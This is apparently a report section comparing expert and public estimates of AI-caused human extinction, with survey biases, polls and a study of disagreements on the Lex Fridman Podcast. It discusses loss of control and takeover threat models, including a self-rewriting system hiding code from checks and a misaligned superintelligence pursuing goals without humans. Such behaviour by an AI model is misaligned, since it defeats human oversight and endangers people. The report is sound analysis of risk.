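After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, publicly supported his warning that AI could cause human extinction. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, reports that Hubinger put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger considered current models low-risk, so his estimate depends on what companies build next. Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, gave no number but told Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, that he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".

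Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman collects two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes older figures from Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei. The two most extreme estimates come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts.

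| Person | Date | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | By 2025 | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Neel Nanda | September 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction, no deadline given |
| Dario Amodei | By 2025 | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | 20% | A catastrophic outcome |
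| Geoffrey Irving | By October 2026 | About 50% | Extinction, no deadline given |
| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Roman Yampolskiy | By 2025 | 99% | Existential catastrophe |

These estimates should not be averaged, because they cover different outcomes and periods and rest on different assumptions. Amodei's figure could include disasters that most people survive. Hubinger and Williams both describe extinction, but Williams's 70 percent over three years works out at about 33 percent a year, while Hubinger's 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year. Williams's figure also assumes that governments and companies do nothing to prevent the disaster. If he thought there was an even chance that they would act and remove the danger, his overall estimate would be 35 percent.

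Most of these figures do not come from a published calculation. They show how worried someone is, and changes in one person's estimate over time can be informative, but the difference between one person's 10 percent and another's 20 percent may reflect little more than temperament. The reasons behind the estimates are more useful because other people can examine them.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

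People who answer a question about extinction can differ greatly from those who do not. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, researchers asked the audience a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50 percent before the event began, ten times the AI researchers' median. The slight change in wording and the more than two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who are already worried are also more likely to attend such an event.

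Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by paying participants and revealing little about the survey's subject in advance. They found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only about 10 percent of participants said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so the sample did not consist mainly of campaigners. But 85 percent of the invited researchers did not respond, so some bias could remain.

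*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety research. Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates. Perhaps studying the arguments makes people more worried, in which case the typical researcher's estimate is too low. But people who are already worried are also more likely to study the arguments. Neither survey can separate these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to teach the arguments to a randomly chosen group and compare its estimates with everyone else's.

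Interests could distort opinions in both directions. LeCun made many of his reassuring arguments while he worked for Meta, which was building AI. Safety researchers and campaign groups receive more money and attention when people are afraid. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which support work on catastrophic risks, paid for Grace and colleagues' survey. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the same risks, supported the national security survey. Scher and colleagues, who want an international halt to the development of superintelligence, write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent. Many do, but the median in the survey of AI researchers was 5 percent for three of the four questions.

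An estimate deserves somewhat more weight when it goes against the interests of the person giving it. Hubinger's warning could damage his employer's reputation and invite regulation. Although a company can look impressive when its staff say its technology might end the world, Anthropic had little to gain from a senior employee agreeing with someone who had just resigned and called the company irresponsible.

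### What the public thinks

Häggström argues that developers should not risk everyone's lives without most people's agreement, so public opinion matters even where it is poorly informed. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, depending on the wording of the question. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about its benefits for science.

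SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53 percent of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (September 2026) reported that about two-thirds saw some risk of this.

Such answers should not be read as probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for a number, they put the chance of major AI-driven harm by 2050 at only 35 percent, well below the experts' 62 percent. Yet most people in the YouGov poll called the destruction of humanity at least somewhat likely. In everyday speech, "somewhat likely" may mean little more than "I can imagine it". The polls show clearly that most Americans want more caution, but they are not independent evidence of how dangerous superintelligence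 would be.

### Where the arguments diverge

Koçak and colleagues tried to find out which claims divide the experts. They used language models to analyse episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* from April 2018 to March 2026, which feature interviews with scientists, entrepreneurs and other guests. The models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the chain of claims supporting them, including claims the guest left unstated. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

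The models then compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, except where both came from the same person. In 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. For these pairs, the models looked for root disagreements, which are those that would remain even if the two speakers settled all their other differences. The table compares how often each kind of claim appeared in the arguments with how often it caused a root disagreement.

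| Kind of claim | Example | Share of claims | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Many good AI systems could contain a bad one | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | People found countermeasures to past technologies | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts together account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, and disputes about definitions account for a small share. The guests spent much of their time on facts but seldom disagreed about them. Koçak and colleagues say that the adversarial collaboration reached the same conclusion by a completely different method, which makes the result more convincing.

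One comparison of expert views contrasts LeCun with Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant at least as intelligent as any system that tries to manipulate them. The assistant would block such attempts much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. He also expects discoveries to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and he expects people to develop countermeasures as they have for earlier technologies.

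Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a bug, while it kept learning and changing itself. Mathematical checks can make errors rarer but can't exclude them, and a system that rewrites itself could store parts of its code where nobody was checking. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Yampolskiy adds that humanity would get no second chance.

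Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to three disagreements: whether capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether having many well-behaved AI systems could make it possible to recover from a failure, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

Neither Yampolskiy's argument nor LeCun's justifies the extreme probability he gives. Yampolskiy's reasoning supports the claim that nobody can guarantee safety for ever, but a risk can be impossible to eliminate and still be small. A 99 percent chance of catastrophe over a century would require an average chance of about 4.5 percent every year. LeCun's defence depends on the protective assistants being trustworthy. If companies train them by the same methods as the systems they are supposed to resist, they could share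 those systems' faults. A risk of effectively zero would also require almost all of the assistants to work.

The study covers only one podcast, whose host chose the guests, and some interviews are years older than today's AI systems. About three-quarters of the conclusions across the whole podcast relied on at least one claim that the models had to infer. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but models also decided which claims conflicted and why. The percentages are therefore less certain than the broad pattern.

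Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible, so an argument about its probability leaves little room for moral disagreement. The small number of disputes about values therefore doesn't show that values are unimportant. Values matter more in deciding how much risk to accept, as in the economic models.

In the study, the pessimists' most common argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The optimists' most common argument, made by ten speakers, was that no credible path leads to superintelligence in the near future. Optimists also argued that designed machines would lack the drives that evolution gave to animals. Of the two optimistic arguments, only the one about drives gives a reason to expect people to be safe alongside a superintelligence. The one about timing becomes less reassuring each time AI does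 something that experts had expected to take decades.
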